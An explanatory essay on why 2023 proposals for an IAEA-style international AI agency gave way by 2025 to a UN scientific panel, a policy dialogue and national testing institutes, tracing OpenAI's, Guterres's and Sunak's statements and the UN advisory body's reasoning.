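# Why ambitions for an international AI agency receded between 2023 and 2025

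## What was proposed in 2023, and what would an AI agency have done?

An international AI agency is a proposed intergovernmental body with its own staff and some power to monitor, verify or enforce rules on advanced artificial intelligence. No such body exists. The idea briefly had high-level support in mid-2023, about six months after the American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI's founders proposed an agency in May, the Secretary-General of the United Nations spoke favourably of one in June, and the press reported that the British prime minister was considering one for London. Each time, the model was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, which since 1957 has promoted peaceful nuclear technology and carried out inspections to detect the diversion of nuclear material to weapons.

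By the end of 2025, instead of an AI agency, governments had created a UN panel of scientists, a recurring UN meeting on AI policy, and a network of national institutes that test AI models. None of them has the power to inspect or enforce. This was a smaller retreat than the headlines of 2023 suggested, because the statements they reported were more tentative.

### OpenAI's statement of May 2023

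On 22 May 2023, OpenAI published *Governance of superintelligence*, by three of its founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They used "superintelligence" to mean future AI systems far more capable than even artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most fields and produce as much as one of the largest corporations of 2023.

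The founders wanted some coordination among the leading developers, either through a joint project under major governments or through an agreed limit on how fast frontier capability could grow each year. They also wanted research on how to make a superintelligence safe. And they thought the world was "likely to eventually need something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts". Any effort above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as computing power, would come under an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, limit how widely developers deployed their systems, and set security requirements. Tracking the use of computing power and energy would help the authority find these efforts, and this was the founders' main reason for hoping the scheme could work.

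On a plain reading, a developer whose project crossed the threshold would have had to give the authority's staff access to its system and pass their tests, and the authority could have held back the release. The founders did not say where the threshold was, who would vote on the standards, or what would happen to a government that refused to admit the staff.

The founders said such an agency would be needed "eventually". Companies would first voluntarily adopt some of the requirements it might one day set, and individual countries could then implement them. The founders also wanted to exempt developers of less capable models, including open-source projects, from licences and audits, and they judged the risks of existing systems to be comparable to those of other Internet technologies. By their own account, then, the agency would have had nothing to inspect when they proposed it. They limited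 its remit to existential risk (human extinction or something comparably final) and left individual countries to decide matters such as what an AI may say. Altman wanted domestic rules sooner. Quartz reported that he had asked the US Congress a week earlier for a national agency to license the development of large models.

The founders more or less took the arrival of superintelligence for granted, and meant the agency to supervise it rather than stop it for good. They held that preventing it altogether would require "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail.

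### Guterres and the limits of his office

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, gave his support three weeks later, on 12 June, at a press briefing where he presented proposals on disinformation and hate speech online. When an Associated Press reporter asked whether the UN should bring world leaders together on AI, Guterres said that he "would be favourable to the idea" of an AI agency inspired by the IAEA (*Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*).

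When asked again for details, he replied that only member states, not the UN Secretariat he heads, could create such a body. A Secretary-General can only recommend one and convene the people who might want it. The IAEA also depended on governments, since its statute took effect only after eighteen states had ratified it, including at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States.

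He also gave modest reasons for liking the model, calling the IAEA a "very solid, knowledge-based institution" which had some regulatory functions, "even if limited". Elsewhere in the same briefing he doubted that fixed rules could keep up with digital technology, since norms written today would probably be out of date tomorrow. He preferred a constant process of codes of conduct and other soft law (non-binding rules), but wanted binding law for certain red lines, giving autonomous weapons as an example. He had recently met Altman and other experts, and remarked that it was not clear exactly what some AI developers meant when they called for regulation. He himself undertook to appoint advisers, including a high-level advisory body on AI, which in the end did not recommend an agency.

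On 18 July the Security Council held its first debate on AI. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres (2023) welcomed calls "from some Member States" for a new UN entity to establish and run agreed mechanisms of monitoring and governance. This was firmer than his answer in June but also vaguer, because he now named three models. The first was the IAEA. The second was the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), through which governments agree technical standards for air travel that each then applies to its own airlines and airports. The third was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose scientists assess published climate research and have no authority over anyone. A government could therefore agree with his remarks whether it wanted a body that carries out inspections or one that only reviews research.

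Guterres also told the Council that AI would be hard to govern because powerful models were already available to the public, private companies led the field to an extent seen in few other strategic technologies, and AI tools, unlike nuclear material, could move around the world leaving very little trace. The last point directly affects whether an inspector would have anything to find.

### What Rishi Sunak actually said

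Evidence of Britain's plans comes more from press briefing than from public commitments. On 3 June the Indian newspaper Eastern Mirror cited a report in *The Times* of London that Downing Street was considering, among other ideas, a global AI authority in London modelled on the IAEA. A British minister had told *The Times* that the country would be "the best place" for it. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, was about to visit Washington, and a commentary for the Wilson Center's *Sunak Meets with Biden* predicted that he would propose a watchdog like the IAEA, an international summit, and a research body connected with CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

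Sunak's public remarks do not match that description. At the leaders' joint appearance on 8 June, transcribed in Biden (2023), *The President's News Conference With Prime Minister Rishi Sunak*, he announced the summit, spoke of "guardrails" to discuss with other countries, and compared the task to the annual climate conferences. Neither leader mentioned an agency. Four days later Sunak (2023), in *PM London Tech Week speech*, said he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation, a phrase that would fit a headquarters in London. But the commitments that accompanied it were the summit, £100 million for a British expert taskforce, and early access to the models of three leading companies. Reuters nonetheless reported the same day, in Global News' *AI watchdog agency proposal gets backing from UN chief*, that Sunak had "also supported the idea" of an international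 watchdog.

The House of Commons Liaison Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) records that on 4 July Greg Clark, a Conservative MP, asked Sunak whether the coming summit was for like-minded countries or for everyone, as the IAEA is. Sunak answered, "We are a long way from anyone establishing an IAEA equivalent for AI," and described the summit as a way to bring people together and share information. In the *New Statesman*, Hayward (2023), in *Sunak lowers expectations for global AI regulation*, took this as the end of any assumption that the summit would transform regulation. On 26 October, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) said he would propose a global panel of experts, inspired by the IPCC, to report on the state of AI science, while Britain founded a national institute to test new models. His answer on binding rules was "not to rush to regulate".

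The public statements don't show whether Downing Street had a plan and dropped it, or whether an adviser's idea reached a newspaper and never became policy. Either way, Britain had settled on a position well short of an inspectorate by July 2023. That was before the UN advisory body had met and eighteen months before a new administration took office in Washington, so later events cannot explain the British position.

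### How the IAEA works

The IAEA's founding statute, which opened for signature in October 1956, ties the agency's help with nuclear projects to checks on how members use it. A member that wants to build a research reactor, for example, can ask the agency for nuclear material, equipment, expertise and help arranging finance. In return, it promises not to use that help for any military purpose and accepts "safeguards", the agency's term for its system of checks. The agency may then examine the plant's design, demand operating records, and send inspectors with access "at all times to all places and data" they need to account for the material. Officials of the host state may accompany the inspectors but may not delay them.

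Under the statute, these rights cover only the agency's own projects and cases where states ask for safeguards. Most inspection today rests on further agreements, which states conclude because the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires them to. According to a tutorial from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), the state first declares its nuclear material and facilities. Inspectors then make routine visits to verify the declarations, and ad hoc visits to check the state's initial report and any changes since. If the agency considers the state's information inadequate, it can call for a special inspection. Inspectors also check whether a plant matches the design the state has described. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards for 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 sites.

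If an inspector finds a breach, the report goes to the Director General and then to the Board of Governors, a committee of member states on which the most advanced nuclear countries always have seats. The Board calls on the offending state to correct the breach and reports it to all members, the General Assembly and the Security Council. If the state still does not comply, the Board can cut off assistance and ask for materials back, and the agency can suspend the state's privileges as a member. The agency has no powers beyond these, so economic sanctions or anything more forceful must come from the Security Council or individual governments.

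Iran shows how this works against a reluctant state. The IAEA found man-made uranium particles at three sites that Iran had never declared, and its Director General complained that Iran had repeatedly given no answer, or no technically credible one, and had tried to clean up the sites. After the military attacks of June 2025, Iran readmitted inspectors, with advance notice, to almost all the undamaged facilities. In November the Director General of the IAEA (2025) was still urging Iran to give them access to the damaged facilities and its stocks of enriched uranium. The legal pressure came from the Security Council's earlier resolutions on Iran, and the US Government's *U.S. Statement* (2025) to the Board noted that these were back in effect. A state can also leave the agency, as North Korea did in 1994 after expelling the inspectors, an example Quartz recalled in its article on OpenAI's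 proposal.

The 2023 proposals look less like the IAEA than the comparison suggests, because neither combined inspections with benefits for the states that accepted them. The authority that OpenAI's founders proposed would have been stronger than the IAEA in one respect, since it could have restricted the deployment of a system directly, while the IAEA's sanction is mainly to withdraw its help. But the founders offered states nothing in exchange for admitting inspectors. In July, Guterres spoke of pooling expertise for all countries and working jointly on AI tools for development, but he said little about inspection.

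### A scale of institutional strength

People who agreed in 2023 that the world needed "an agency" could mean quite different bodies. The policy analyst Ryan Nabil complained about this at the time in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*. He understood Altman to want a body like the IAEA and Sunak to want something like CERN, which is a shared laboratory and does not regulate. It helps to sort such bodies by what they can do to a state or company that does not want oversight.

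| Step | What the body does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assessing evidence | Experts report on what the research shows | IPCC |
| 2. Discussing policy | Governments meet and compare positions | The summit Sunak announced |
| 3. Testing jointly | Technical staff from several countries examine AI models together or share methods | Joint work by national AI safety institutes |
| 4. Setting standards | Members agree common rules, which each applies at home | ICAO |
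| 5. Verifying | Inspectors or technical instruments check that states or companies keep their commitments | IAEA safeguards |
| 6. Enforcing | The body penalises a breach or blocks the activity | Security Council sanctions |

The steps are ordered by how much a government gives up. Joining a body on the first step takes some money and attention, while joining one on the fifth means admitting outsiders to places the government would prefer to keep closed. Real organisations span several steps. The IAEA, for example, sets safety standards, carries out verification, and has limited power on the sixth step because it can suspend assistance. A body on a higher step is not necessarily more effective, since a good scientific panel may achieve more than an inspectorate that no government admits.

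OpenAI's proposal belongs on the fifth step and, because it included the power to restrict deployment, partly on the sixth. Guterres was cautiously considering the fifth step in June, and his three models in July ranged from the first to the fifth. Sunak's position in July was on the second step. By October he was adding an expert panel, which belongs on the first, and a national institute whose work could support the third.

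Ambitions recede on this scale when the highest step that influential people still ask for is lower than before. That can happen even as institutions multiply. Between 2023 and 2025, governments built new AI bodies on the lower steps while talk of the fifth and sixth faded. The proposals for those two steps had never been draft treaties. OpenAI had no power to found an intergovernmental agency, and Guterres said outright that he had none either. Of the three, only Sunak led a government, and he had asked for the least.

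## Why did the UN advisory body decide against recommending an agency?

Guterres could not create an agency, but he could ask experts whether governments should. On 26 October 2023 he appointed the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (the UN advisory body) for twelve months. In September 2024 its members published a report with seven recommendations for AI governance at the UN. They wrote that they did "not currently recommend" an agency, but they left the option open by setting out what one might do and what might one day make it necessary.

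### Who sat on the body and what Guterres asked of it

Guterres chose the body's 39 members, who came from 33 countries, from more than 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. They served in a personal capacity, so their conclusions did not bind any government or company. The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, a former Spanish secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google. The other members included Mira Murati, then chief technology officer of OpenAI; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on extinction risks from AI; the Chinese scholars Zeng Yi and Zhang Linghan; and Ian Bremmer, an American political scientist who runs a political risk consultancy. Amandeep Singh Gill, the Secretary-General's envoy on technology, was also a member, and his office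 supplied the staff.

The UN first proposed the advisory body in 2020, well before ChatGPT and the enthusiasm for an international AI agency. The body's terms of reference asked for a first report by the end of 2023 on the options for international governance, and a second by 31 August 2024 that "may provide detailed recommendations on the functions, form, and timelines" for a new international agency. This wording allowed the members to recommend an agency but did not require them to.

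Other clauses also pointed towards a modest answer, telling members to avoid duplicating existing forums and to "fully respect current UN structures as well as national, regional, and industry prerogatives". An inspectorate with the right to enter AI laboratories would be hard to reconcile with those prerogatives unless governments and companies first agreed to give some of them up. In a joint paper for the advisory body, the UN System Chief Executives Board (2024), on which the heads of the existing UN agencies sit, made the case for those agencies by describing how current UN institutions and legal norms could be applied to AI. In September, before the appointments, Gill also described the body modestly, as the "first step" toward international AI governance (Tech Brew, 2023).

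### The interim report turned from institutions to functions

The UN AI Advisory Body produced its first report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2023), in under two months and published it on 21 December. The members adopted the principle that "form follows function", meaning they would decide what international governance had to do before asking what sort of institution should do it. They had looked at eleven existing organisations, including the IAEA, ICAO and the IPCC, and concluded that AI had too many uses and too many interested parties for an exact copy of any of them to work. They proposed no single model for the time being.

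Instead they listed seven functions and arranged them by what they called institutional "hardness", much like the scale of steps in the previous section. Scanning the horizon and building scientific consensus were at the soft end, and compliance and accountability at the hard end. They then divided the work into fifteen narrower tasks and estimated how long each would take to set up:

| Task | Estimated time to set up |
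|---|---|
| Scientific assessment, horizon scanning, regular meetings of governments | 6–12 months |
| Standard setting, help for poorer countries, joint research | 12–24 months |
| Negotiating binding or non-binding norms | 24–36 months |
| Enforcement, emergency response, monitoring and verification | More than 36 months |

The last row begins in 2027, counting from the date of the report. Before their 2024 consultations, the members had therefore placed verification, the function that distinguishes an agency from a panel or a conference, more than two years after the deadline for their own final report. Even their "enforcement" was limited to schemes for mutual reassurance, information sharing, dispute settlement and liability, with no mention of penalties for states.

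The interim report left room for a new institution, however. The members wrote that they could not rule out that binding global norms and enforcement might be needed, or that a rogue AI might escape control. They wanted new coordinating and supervisory functions and thought these should go to "a new organizational structure". They promised to explore institutional forms in the next phase. The United Nations' press release, *UN AI Advisory Body calls for grounding artificial intelligence in universal principles* (2023), referred to "tasks for a potential institution" in its headline. A supporter of an agency could reasonably have expected a design to follow.

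Still, the shift to functions changed the argument. The members accepted that either single institutions or a network could carry out those functions. If existing bodies can share the work, anyone who wants a new one has to show that they cannot do it adequately. In mid-2023, nobody had been asking OpenAI's founders or Guterres to show this.

### The reasons given in September 2024

The advisory body consulted widely from January to May 2024. Its members and their staff briefed UN member states in January, March and April, attended G7 and G20 meetings, and visited China and Silicon Valley within a week of each other. They received more than 250 written submissions and held 18 expert discussions on particular subjects, then wrote the final report in under three months.

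The panel's members had already declined to recommend an intergovernmental body when a draft of their report leaked in July 2024. Cameron Kerry, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, noted this in his August analysis of the draft, *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN's blueprint* (Kerry, 2024).

The final report, the UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), appeared on 19 September. It has seven recommendations:

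- an international scientific panel that would report every year on the capabilities and risks of AI;
- a policy dialogue among governments and others, twice a year;
- an exchange to keep a register of AI standards and find gaps in them;
- a network of centres to train officials and researchers;
- a global fund to help poorer countries obtain computing power, data and models;
- a framework of common principles for the data used to train AI;
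- a small AI office in the UN Secretariat to support the rest.

The panel belongs on the first step of the scale and the dialogue on the second. The standards exchange falls short of the fourth step because it would have compared other organisations' standards without issuing its own. The remaining proposals concern money, training, data and staff. None of the proposals on the list involves anything close to inspection.

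The members gave their main explanation in paragraph 181, where they argued for the AI office. They wrote that their consultations had made clear that the case for an agency with powers of reporting, monitoring, verification and enforcement "has not been made thus far", and that member states had so far shown little enthusiasm for paying for "an expensive new organization". In the next paragraph, they added that they were mindful of the UN's shortcomings and of what "could realistically be achieved within a year".

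These reasons are separate, because states might refuse to pay for an agency even if they need one. The strength of the case for an agency depends on the risks and on what an inspector could do about them. The wording of the first point is also ambiguous. It could mean that the members had studied the arguments and found them weak, or that few of the people they consulted had argued for an agency.

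A survey the advisory body commissioned gives some idea of the views it was hearing. In May 2024, 348 experts from 68 countries rated how worried they were that various harms from AI would become substantially worse within eighteen months. Overall, 71% were concerned or very concerned. Of fourteen kinds of harm, damage to the integrity of information ranked near the top, averaging above 4 out of 5. Unintended autonomous actions by AI systems and unintended interactions between AI systems ranked lowest among both Western and other respondents, averaging around 3, or "somewhat concerned".

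OpenAI's founders had wanted inspectors because AI systems might escape human control, but the experts surveyed put this kind of danger at the bottom of the list. The time frame counted against it, since the survey covered eighteen months and the founders were thinking about a decade. Inspectors might also help against a danger that worried the respondents more, the use of AI by states in war, which had an average rating above 4 in both groups. But the advisory body's members wanted the UN's new AI office to concentrate on civilian uses. The survey therefore helps explain why they thought the case for an agency was unproven, at least over the period they had chosen to consider.

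The advisory body offers thinner evidence on whether states wanted an agency. Paragraph 181 names no governments and mentions no objection except expense, although a government might equally object to admitting inspectors or to letting a rival help run the agency. The annex on consultations lists meetings and dates but not what anyone said. Kerry offers some outside support, observing that the General Assembly passed two resolutions on AI in 2024, one led by the United States in March and one initiated by China in July, and that both put development first. He thought many member states cared more about getting the benefits of AI than about the safety questions that occupy policy circles. His view may be biased, since he wanted the UN to leave AI safety to smaller groups of countries, but the resolutions are a matter of record.

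### Why the members would not copy an existing agency

Near the end of the report, the members returned to the question in their terms of reference. They had met people who expected boundless benefits from AI and people who feared extinction, and because they did not know who was right, they had concentrated on near-term risks and opportunities. They also knew that large international institutions are difficult to build in practice, and wrote in paragraph 191 that this was why they proposed a network with "light and agile support". Three paragraphs later, they stated that they did not currently recommend an agency.

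They then went through the usual comparisons, beginning with nuclear energy. They called the IAEA's exchange of help for safeguards a "grand bargain" and saw several obstacles to a similar one for AI. Nuclear energy involves well-defined processes and specific materials, which are unevenly distributed and largely held by states. "AI" is a loose term for something with very many uses, and the most powerful systems are spread across companies as well as countries. The members also expected that AI weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, would not be expensive to build or difficult to hide. Academic critics have challenged the nuclear comparison much more forcefully, as a later section describes.

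An early plan to pool nuclear fuel for peaceful purposes had not worked as intended. The advisory body's members thought CERN was a better model for sharing a technology's benefits, because it pools money, talent and equipment. But experimental physics can be done around one large machine, and they thought AI needed a more distributed arrangement.

The members also found the comparison with aviation and shipping imperfect, because ICAO and its maritime counterpart deal with established technologies whose civilian uses are easy to separate from military ones, which is not true of general-purpose AI. Both organizations also rely on a well-established network of national regulators. Even so, the members admired how ICAO's standards take effect. An aircraft that leaves New York can land in Geneva without a new safety audit because both countries accept the same rules, and an airline that ignores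 them risks losing access to foreign markets.

The advisory body doubted that governments would accept a treaty organisation, so it was drawn to examples from finance, where rules work without treaties. In the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to combat money laundering, governments review one another's compliance, and those that fall short suffer in reputation. The Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created in 2009, monitors risks to the financial system as a whole. Neither has the right to send inspectors into a country.

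The members' comparisons showed that no existing organisation could simply be copied, which doesn't mean that AI cannot have an agency. Hardly anybody had proposed an exact copy, and the members themselves, in a box on the lessons of past institutions, advised readers not to dwell on which one AI most resembles. Two of those lessons favour the stronger institutions. The members wrote that severe risks often call for global monitoring, citing the IAEA and the Financial Stability Board, and that a similar need for a new AI institution might arise as the risks became clearer. The comparisons explain why the members had no ready-made design to recommend, but not why they stopped short of working one out.

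### What would reopen the question

The UN AI Advisory Body did partly outline a design. It wrote that if the risks of AI became "more serious, and more concentrated", states might need to consider an institution with powers of monitoring, reporting, verification and enforcement. It also pointed out that controls on other dangerous technologies had developed in stages. Limits on chemical weapons began with the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907, continued with the Geneva Protocol of 1925, and led to a full convention in 1993.

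In paragraph 207 they suggested developments that could justify a move to an agency:

- the prospect that someone will develop AI systems that people cannot control or contain;
- the deployment of systems that nobody can trace back to a person, a company or a state;
- signs of "superintelligence" in AI systems, which they said was absent from the systems of 2024.

The advisory body listed six functions an international AI agency could have: setting standards and norms for AI safety; monitoring systems that could threaten international peace or cause grave breaches of human rights; receiving and investigating reports of incidents and misuse; verifying that parties comply with their international obligations; coordinating accountability, emergency responses and remedies after an accident; and promoting cooperation on peaceful uses of AI.

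This list of functions is fuller than what either OpenAI or Guterres had offered in 2023. It covers the fourth and fifth steps of the scale, and the last function resembles the promotional half of the IAEA's work. The members also suggested, in paragraph 205, that a future mechanism might combine enforceable red lines with pooled research and shared benefits, so that states would benefit from complying. The 2023 proposals had lacked such an exchange. But the list includes no power to punish a breach or stop a company from releasing a system, although the members had mentioned enforcement a page earlier. In that respect, their hypothetical agency was weaker than the authority OpenAI's founders had in mind.

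The members' terms of reference covered functions, form and timelines. The members addressed functions, said that the form would need tailoring, and replaced the timeline with conditions. Those conditions are loose. The members did not say how to measure the prospect of an uncontrollable system or what would count as a sign of superintelligence. They assigned nobody to declare that a threshold had been crossed and set no date for a review. They proposed a "watching brief" in which the scientific panel could commission research on the question and governments could use the policy dialogue to share incident reports. Member states would decide whether to begin formal negotiations.

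The members also saw the main danger in their own approach. They wrote in paragraph 206 that AI systems are fast, autonomous and opaque, so a response that waits for a threat to emerge may come too late. They proposed continued scientific assessment and dialogue so that the world would not be taken by surprise. But they had estimated in their interim report that verification would take more than three years to set up. If governments waited for one of the thresholds before starting, inspectors would arrive at least three years after uncontrollable or untraceable systems had become a concern. The first threshold reduces this problem slightly because it refers to the prospect of such systems, so governments could act on a forecast, but the members did not say how strong that forecast would have to be. The later section on causes covers whether events have since met any of these conditions.

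### Judgement, forecast or postponement?

The report can be read as a judgement that an agency was a bad idea, as a forecast that states would not accept one, or as a decision to postpone the question. Members who discussed it publicly leaned towards different readings.

Artigas came closest to calling an agency unnecessary. GZERO Media's *What the UN sees in AI* reports that, at a panel discussion chaired by Bremmer, she noted that the group had stopped short of recommending a new agency and felt that existing frameworks were enough for its goals. Gill presented the decision as a postponement. ABC News' *UN experts urge United Nations to lay foundations for global governance* reports that he told journalists at the launch that an agency was not needed for now, "but it's not saying that we would never need something like that", and that the body wanted the possibility studied. Jimena Sofía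 Viveros Álvarez, an international lawyer, sounded least satisfied with the outcome. In an interview for Silicon Republic's *UN AI body*, she said that plans for an agency with enforcement functions "should continue to be discussed" so that the governance system could be fully effective.

These differences are unsurprising, since the document represents "a majority consensus" and no member had to endorse every point. Members may have disagreed more sharply in private. Some were company employees, including one of the co-chairs, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that they blocked an agency, and one of the companies represented, OpenAI, had suggested creating one.

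The report makes only a limited judgement on the merits of an agency. The members thought the case unproven at the level of risk they saw in 2024. They did not think it mistaken, or they would hardly have drawn up six functions and a set of conditions. According to the executive summary, the calculation "may" change if the risks grow more acute, while paragraph 192 uses "will". One verb is weak evidence of a difference in view, but both versions leave the question open.

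The forecast about states probably did more to settle the outcome. The members had chosen to recommend what could be achieved within a year, and they had earlier estimated that verification would take more than three. An agency would not have met that standard, however good the case for it. In their conclusion, the members acknowledged hesitating between what seemed feasible and "lofty ambition". They wrote that they had resolved to do both, but on the agency they chose what seemed feasible. The timing encouraged this choice, because world leaders were due to adopt the Global Digital Compact, the UN agreement that would deal with AI, three days after the report appeared.

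Member states later took up only part of even this light package, which suggests that the forecast was right and an agency would have fared badly. But the forecast was also partly self-fulfilling. Because the experts did not propose an agency, no government had to explain publicly why it opposed one, and governments that might have supported one had no text to unite behind. Guterres, who had been favourable to an agency in June 2023, did not press for one either, and he gave the recommendations his full support at the launch.

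The advisory body postponed recommending an agency because the case for one was unproven and it expected the proposal to be refused. But the members had already put enforcement at the far end of their timetable in December 2023, before the 2024 consultations in which, by their account, they found little appetite for an agency. This order of events suggests that the expected refusal doesn't fully explain the postponement, and that the consultations confirmed a sequence the members had already chosen.

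Judging from two critics, a small sample, the members also faced little outside pressure to choose differently. Kerry thought that even the AI office and the standards exchange gave the UN too large a role. Global Partners Digital, a London organisation that works on human rights and technology and had supported the members throughout, had the opposite complaint. In *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024), it regretted that they had abandoned "form follows function" and produced a "plug-in" proposal to fill gaps in the existing patchwork. Yet it was asking for stronger coordination of norms, not an inspectorate, and had not been in a hurry for a new institution. In April, Global Partners Digital and ECNL (2024) had called on the UN to assess the effects on human rights before it established any new body for AI.

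The advisory body decided against recommending an agency before the events that people most often blame for the decline of international ambitions, so none of those events can have caused the decision. Its final report came out nearly seven weeks before Donald Trump won the US presidential election of November 2024, four months before the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that persuaded many observers that China was close behind the United States, and almost five months before the Paris summit of February 2025, where investment took precedence over safety. The leaked draft shows that the body had made the decision by July 2024. Rivalry between states in general may well have contributed, because the members were already writing in 2024 of "geopolitical competition pushing back against collaboration" in science and technology, and of international suspicions that could get in the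 way of collective action.

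## What did UN member states create instead?

While the advisory body was still working, diplomats in New York were drafting the agreement that determined what the UN would create. Four texts that the General Assembly adopted between March 2024 and August 2025 led to a panel of 40 experts and a yearly meeting on AI policy. States scaled back the panel and the meeting over successive drafts, but the drafts show no sign that anyone removed a proposal for an agency.

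### Two resolutions and a compact

The first two texts, the American-led resolution 78/265 of 21 March 2024 and the Chinese-led resolution 78/311 of 1 July, created no new institution. Such resolutions do not bind states, so neither sponsor accepted any limit on its own companies.

The third text was the Global Digital Compact, which world leaders adopted on 22 September 2024 as an annex to a broader agreement, the Pact for the Future. The UN missions of Sweden and Zambia wrote the drafts after consulting other states. The first draft of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024) was the most ambitious, and the May and June drafts were weaker in most respects. The drafters never officially published the July version, but it leaked, and Surasky listed the changes in a post on a personal blog, *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found* (2024).

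| Draft | Scientific panel | Meetings | AI fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2024 | Reports every six months, with early warnings if necessary | Yearly dialogue of experts, including staff of AI safety institutes | Target of $100 million |
| 15 May 2024 | Reports at no fixed interval, on AI and other emerging technologies | Yearly contact group of officials responsible for AI safety | Initial $100 million |
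| 26 June 2024 | Yearly reports, on AI alone | Yearly dialogue of member states | No amount |
| 12 July 2024 (leaked) | Assessments at no fixed interval | Dialogue at no fixed interval | Secretary-General to suggest ways of financing |

The May draft came closest to joint testing, the third step of the scale, because officials in its contact group would have worked on shared approaches to managing risk. Six weeks later the group was gone, and so was the panel's task of helping to develop common methods for assessing AI systems, as Digital Watch's *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available* noted. Losing that task was less conspicuous than losing the fund's $100 million, but arguably more serious for anyone hoping for inspections later, because inspectors need an agreed way to measure what they find.

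In July the drafters tried to close the text by a "silence procedure", under which a draft passes unless a state objects by a deadline. According to Surasky, the objectors included the European Union, the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the G77, the main bloc of developing countries. They reopened the paragraphs on AI, among others. *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*, from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), reproduces the final wording on the panel and the dialogue, which stayed close to the July version. Because so many sides objected, the weakening is hard to blame on one government. It also happened six months before Donald Trump returned to office.

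None of these drafts proposed an agency. Some states may still have wanted one, because the drafters wrote down what they thought could win agreement, and a delegation might have raised the idea in a speech or written submission without getting it into the text. But the April draft opened the negotiations, when drafters can most easily ask for too much, and it still proposed nothing above the lower steps.

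The panel and the dialogue were both in the Compact's draft of April 2024, and diplomats had been negotiating them for months when the advisory body recommended them in its final report that September. This complicates the usual account, repeated by Minkara for the UN's information centre in Washington, that the panel was the direct product of the advisory body's recommendation. The body's interim report of December 2023 may still have influenced the April draft, since it listed scientific assessment and regular meetings among the quickest tasks to set up.

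### From the Compact to resolution 79/325

The Compact left the details to a further resolution, and Costa Rica and Spain led the talks. CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* reports that in their first draft, dated 19 March 2025, they asked the Secretary-General to set up a secretariat for the two bodies. By June, the request was only for "appropriate Secretariat support" within existing resources.

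The drafters also changed who would choose the experts. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* describes a May draft in which an independent committee of twenty would have appointed them. Member states would have nominated and elected half of the committee, and the Secretary-General would have named the other half. The June drafts replaced the committee with a process in which the Secretary-General would propose a list of experts and the General Assembly would appoint them. This later allowed the United States to demand a vote.

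The most revealing changes were to paragraph 8, on what the talks should lead to:

- In June, the second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) promised only a chapter on AI governance in the review of the Compact due in 2027.
- The third United Nations revision, also from June, provided for a separate General Assembly resolution on AI governance before that review.
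- The fourth United Nations revision, of 17 July, replaced this with a declaration for governments to negotiate and for companies and others to endorse.
- In the final text, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), governments will hold "consultations" to agree on "common understandings" about priority areas.

Ambition rose during June and fell over the next two months. A separate resolution could have opened talks on a stronger institution. Common understandings are a looser commitment, but they still go further than the chapter the drafters began with.

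Other parts of the text became stricter. The second revision only encouraged candidates for the panel to disclose conflicts of interest, while the final version requires them to. The final version also allows no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation, and bars UN employees. States evidently wanted the panel to be credible, even as they kept it weak.

They also tightened the exclusion of military AI. In the second revision, the phrase "non-military domain" described only the Compact. In the third it also covered the new resolution, and in the fourth the activities of the panel and the dialogue as well. This excludes the diversion of civilian technology to weapons, where the comparison with the IAEA is closest. It also excludes the use of AI by states in war, a danger that the advisory body's survey had ranked high.

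The Assembly adopted the resolution on 26 August 2025, without a vote, according to the UN General Assembly record. The Trump administration, then seven months in office, did not force a vote on the founding of either body, though that falls short of supporting the resolution.

### The UN Scientific Panel

The UN Scientific Panel, formally the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members who serve in a personal capacity for three years. Their main product is an annual "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report that brings together existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. They can also write shorter briefs on particular subjects, set up working groups and consult outside experts. The resolution gives them no right to examine a company's models or demand documents from a government. The panel therefore belongs on the first step of the scale, assessing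 evidence.

Guterres chose his list of 40 from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The General Assembly appointed all 40 on 12 February 2026, by 117 votes to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members recorded no position, so the margin somewhat overstates members' enthusiasm.

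The American representative had asked for the recorded vote. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, she called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would determine economic and strategic competition. The panel can't regulate anything, so she was presumably objecting to the UN taking up AI at all, or to what the panel might lead to. Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated, citing links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. The same source gives no reasons for Paraguay or Tunisia.

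Most of the other speakers welcomed the appointments, including China, which wanted the panel to treat help for developing countries as a "core issue". But the government that opposes the panel has jurisdiction over many of the leading AI companies, and it would be very unlikely to admit inspectors when it opposes even a body that can only write reports.

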